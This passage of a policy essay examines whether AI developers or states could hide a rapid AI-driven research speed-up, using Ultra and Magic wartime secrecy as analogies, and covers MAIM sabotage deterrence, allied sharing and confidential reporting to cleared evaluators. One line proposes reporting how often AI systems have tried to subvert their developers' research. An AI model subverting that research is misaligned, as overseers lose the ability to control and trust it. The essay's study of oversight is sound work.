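| Computing takes a larger share of research spending | Experiments have become bigger | The company |
| Models need less computing power to reach the same test score | Researchers elsewhere published a better method | Outsiders, for models with known training costs |

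Each sign is weak evidence alone, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. The German naval investigators of 1941 instead considered each suspicious case separately. If a company cut its research staff while greatly increasing its internal use of AI, and its models kept improving faster than before, the combination would be much harder to explain away than any one of those signs.

### Who would not be told

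A company that feared leaks might restrict knowledge of the speed-up to a few executives and the researchers who used the newest models. It might leave out safety staff working on the public models, most of its directors, and its regulators.

Hiding the acceleration could do harm even if nothing leaked. Suppose regulators expect a dangerous capability in twelve months and need nine to prepare for it. If the research is secretly running at twice the speed they assume, the capability arrives in six months and they are three months late. Safety staff could mistime their tests for the same reason, and directors could approve a plan for the next model without knowing how little time people would have to examine it.

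Pearl Harbor suggests that people who hold a secret tend to underestimate the harm of withholding it. They can easily imagine a leak and the blame that would follow, but they rarely learn what a colleague would have noticed if told. Still, nobody can say what Admiral Kimmel would have done with Magic, and better-informed safety staff might not prevent an accident.

Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set up a team to monitor the internal use of its AI systems and a board to oversee decisions about that use. They would give staff different levels of access according to need. The American Ultra officers would have warned them against using job titles to judge that need. A researcher who tests the next model may need to know the true rate of progress more than a vice-president does.

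### Employees, newspapers and elections

Most people who knew about Ultra and Magic wanted the Allies to win and believed that silence would help. The secrets still reached a *Chicago Tribune* reporter, a crowd at an airfield on Guadalcanal and a presidential candidate. An AI company can rely much less on its employees' loyalty. They can resign and join a competitor, and some may think their own employer is the danger.

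*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. Getting anyone to believe the reports may be harder than setting up the channels. The German navy dismissed an accurate warning in August 1943, and the public hears so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might mistake a true one for advertising.

If a newspaper did print the story, the company would face a choice like the one Mitchell faced over the *Tribune*. To win in court, it would have to explain why the information was valuable, which would confirm the story. The company would also have less public sympathy than the US Navy had, because readers would have a strong interest in knowing.

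General Marshall persuaded Dewey to keep quiet by explaining that American lives depended on it. A chief executive who asked a candidate to keep quiet about a company's research could not make that argument. Government officials might be able to, if a hostile state really was close to stealing the technology, but they would also be protecting themselves from questions about their own policy. The secret in 1944 concerned what Roosevelt had done three years earlier. Voters would lose more by not knowing about a secret speed-up in AI, because the winner of the election would have to write or reject laws on it.

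### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

Some writers on AI risk think a company could hide even an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that within months they surpass people in almost every field. They consider this somewhat unlikely but worth worrying about. The company might want secrecy for fear of theft, public panic or a government takeover. It would already have most of the data centres it needed, and could pay for them by selling weaker models. Bletchley Park had to trust thousands of people, but a company whose research staff were mostly AI systems would have far fewer people who could resign or talk to a reporter.

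One reply is that competition makes this unlikely. Several companies have models of similar quality, and cheap models can do much of what the best ones do. A company that stopped selling its best models would risk losing customers, and then investors, to its rivals. Progress may also be gradual, with no sudden jump to conceal. And if only one or two companies could make such rapid gains, outsiders would at least know which companies to watch.

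This argument is convincing against total secrecy lasting years. It is weaker against a delay of several months, because companies already keep models internal for that long and an intelligence explosion might not take longer. Competition also gives a company a reason to withhold the one model that does its research, even while it sells the rest.

### A state project and the threat of sabotage

A state would have more power than a company to punish leaks and to fund research without revenue from customers. But it would also alarm other states more.

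*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons that overcame even nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not rely on promises that it would not use them. The rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

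In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. The acceleration that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 would not count as fully autonomous, because people still directed or supervised the work. But a foreign intelligence service might not be able to tell the difference, or might act before finding out.

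Arnold's main objection is that states cannot observe each other well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme and attack by mistake, or overlook a new algorithm and respond too late. Each state also has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so what its rivals do see is less reliable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, similarly finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress.

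Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that saboteurs may run out of methods as their targets improve their defences. Axelrod and Iliev studied this problem in software flaws. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

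Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals. They recommend inspections and regular talks to reduce the danger, and argue that threats can work without exact red lines. They also say that in most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond to fully automated research. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage anyway. But their proposals depend on inspections, which a state that wanted to hide its progress would refuse.

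Concealment could itself provoke an attack. Let b be a rival's estimate of the chance that a project will bring its owner dominance, D the loss the rival expects if it does, and C the cost of an attack that would stop it, including retaliation. The rival has reason to attack when

b × D > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 100 and C is 20, so the rival attacks if b is above 20 per cent. b starts at 10 per cent, but then the rival discovers that the other state has been hiding a large data centre. If the rival thinks such concealment is four times as likely in a bid for dominance as in ordinary research, b rises to about 31 per cent. If the state had declared the data centre and opened it to inspectors, b might have stayed at 10 per cent. During the war, Britain did not have to worry that hiding Ultra would provoke a German attack, because Germany was already attacking.

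The danger also depends on how quickly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is behind has little reason to attack if its rival gains gradually, since it loses by attacking and can tolerate the gap. It has much more reason if a small lead might suddenly become decisive. A state that hides gradual progress and then reveals it all at once could therefore make it look like a sudden breakthrough.

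Two RAND essays propose ways to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, and warn that the race is driven by the belief that the first state to succeed will win an overwhelming prize. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to sabotage the rival, and perhaps less reason to hide a lead of its own.

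### When would a state share with its allies?

Britain shared the magnetron because American factories could make it in large numbers. A country with good AI researchers but too few chips or power stations might likewise share its methods with an ally that has more. Even the United States depends on allies for chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors. Allied governments might therefore learn something about a large secret project from its orders.

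Allies may also need reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even friendly states to worry about fully automated research, because they too would suffer if its owner lost control. Telling allies only the conclusions might not reassure them, as the French protests against American estimates showed.

A state could reasonably tell its allies how fast its research was going, since a leak would give rivals nothing to copy. Methods and trained models would need common security rules, like those in BRUSA, because a leak by one careless partner could end the advantage for all the allies. Even strict rules may not stop a spy with authorised access, as Cairncross showed at Bletchley. Software flaws are the most urgent information to share if the allies use the same software. BRUSA set a precedent with its promise to warn a partner whose ciphers were no longer safe.

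A developer has to consider its suppliers, its investors and its government. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could offer its government information about internal systems in return for energy and better security. This exchange could help both, but it could also make the government reluctant to criticise a company it had come to depend on.

### Arguments for confidentiality and disclosure

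The strongest argument for confidentiality is that a careful developer can use its lead to make AI safer. If it is six months ahead, it can spend some of that time testing its models and correcting faults. Publishing its methods would help competitors who might be less careful to catch up, and so would weak security that let the methods be stolen. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts to METR's assessment partly on these grounds. Early disclosure might also frighten a government into passing a badly written law or persuade a rival state to develop AI faster.

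This is a good reason to protect methods and trained models. It is a weaker reason to hide the speed-up, because a competitor who hears that research has doubled in speed still has to work out how. The argument also assumes that the developer is careful and will not use its lead only to get further ahead. Outsiders cannot judge that if they do not know the lead exists.

The strongest argument for disclosure is that other people would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. British and American civilians did not know about Ultra either, but most of them supported the war it served. There is no comparable agreement that one company should build superintelligence as fast as it can. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could privately accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before those institutions could respond. A developer would also give up less by disclosing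 its speed-up than Britain would have by disclosing Ultra, because the speed-up would still work after others learned of it.

Companies may even benefit from disclosure in the long run. AI Frontiers compares a possible AI disaster with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which public backlash and strict regulation stalled construction of new American plants until 2013. A backlash against AI would probably be worse if the company responsible had known of the danger and concealed it.

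### Reporting to a few cleared outsiders

Confidential reporting could reconcile some of these interests. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to government in confidence, such as how they divide their computing power and how often AI systems have tried to subvert their research. The figures could possibly be combined into industry-wide totals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that companies also estimate how much of their research AI has automated, using measures such as the share of code and experiments that AI agents complete.

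Industry totals can hide a large speedup at one company. If three companies of equal size had sped up their research by factors of 1.2, 1.3 and 2, readers would see only the average, 1.5. At least some of the cleared readers would need the separate figures.

The Ultra representatives, who did not answer to the generals they advised, are a useful model for cleared evaluators at AI companies. Such an evaluator would need access to the evidence, an employer other than the company, and someone to tell. Some people were cleared to read Magic in 1941, but the commanders in Hawaii still did not receive it. An evaluator who found that research was moving much faster than regulators assumed should be able to warn them and publish a plain statement of the speed, even if the methods stayed secret.

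Confidential reporting would work best for methods, where outsiders mostly need to know that someone competent has reviewed them. It would be a poor substitute for telling the public about the speed-up, because a handful of cleared readers cannot prepare schools, employers or voters for it. The secrecy could also outlast its purpose, as it did with Ultra. An agreement on confidential AI reports should therefore set a publication date for each one, and require the company to persuade someone outside it before any delay.
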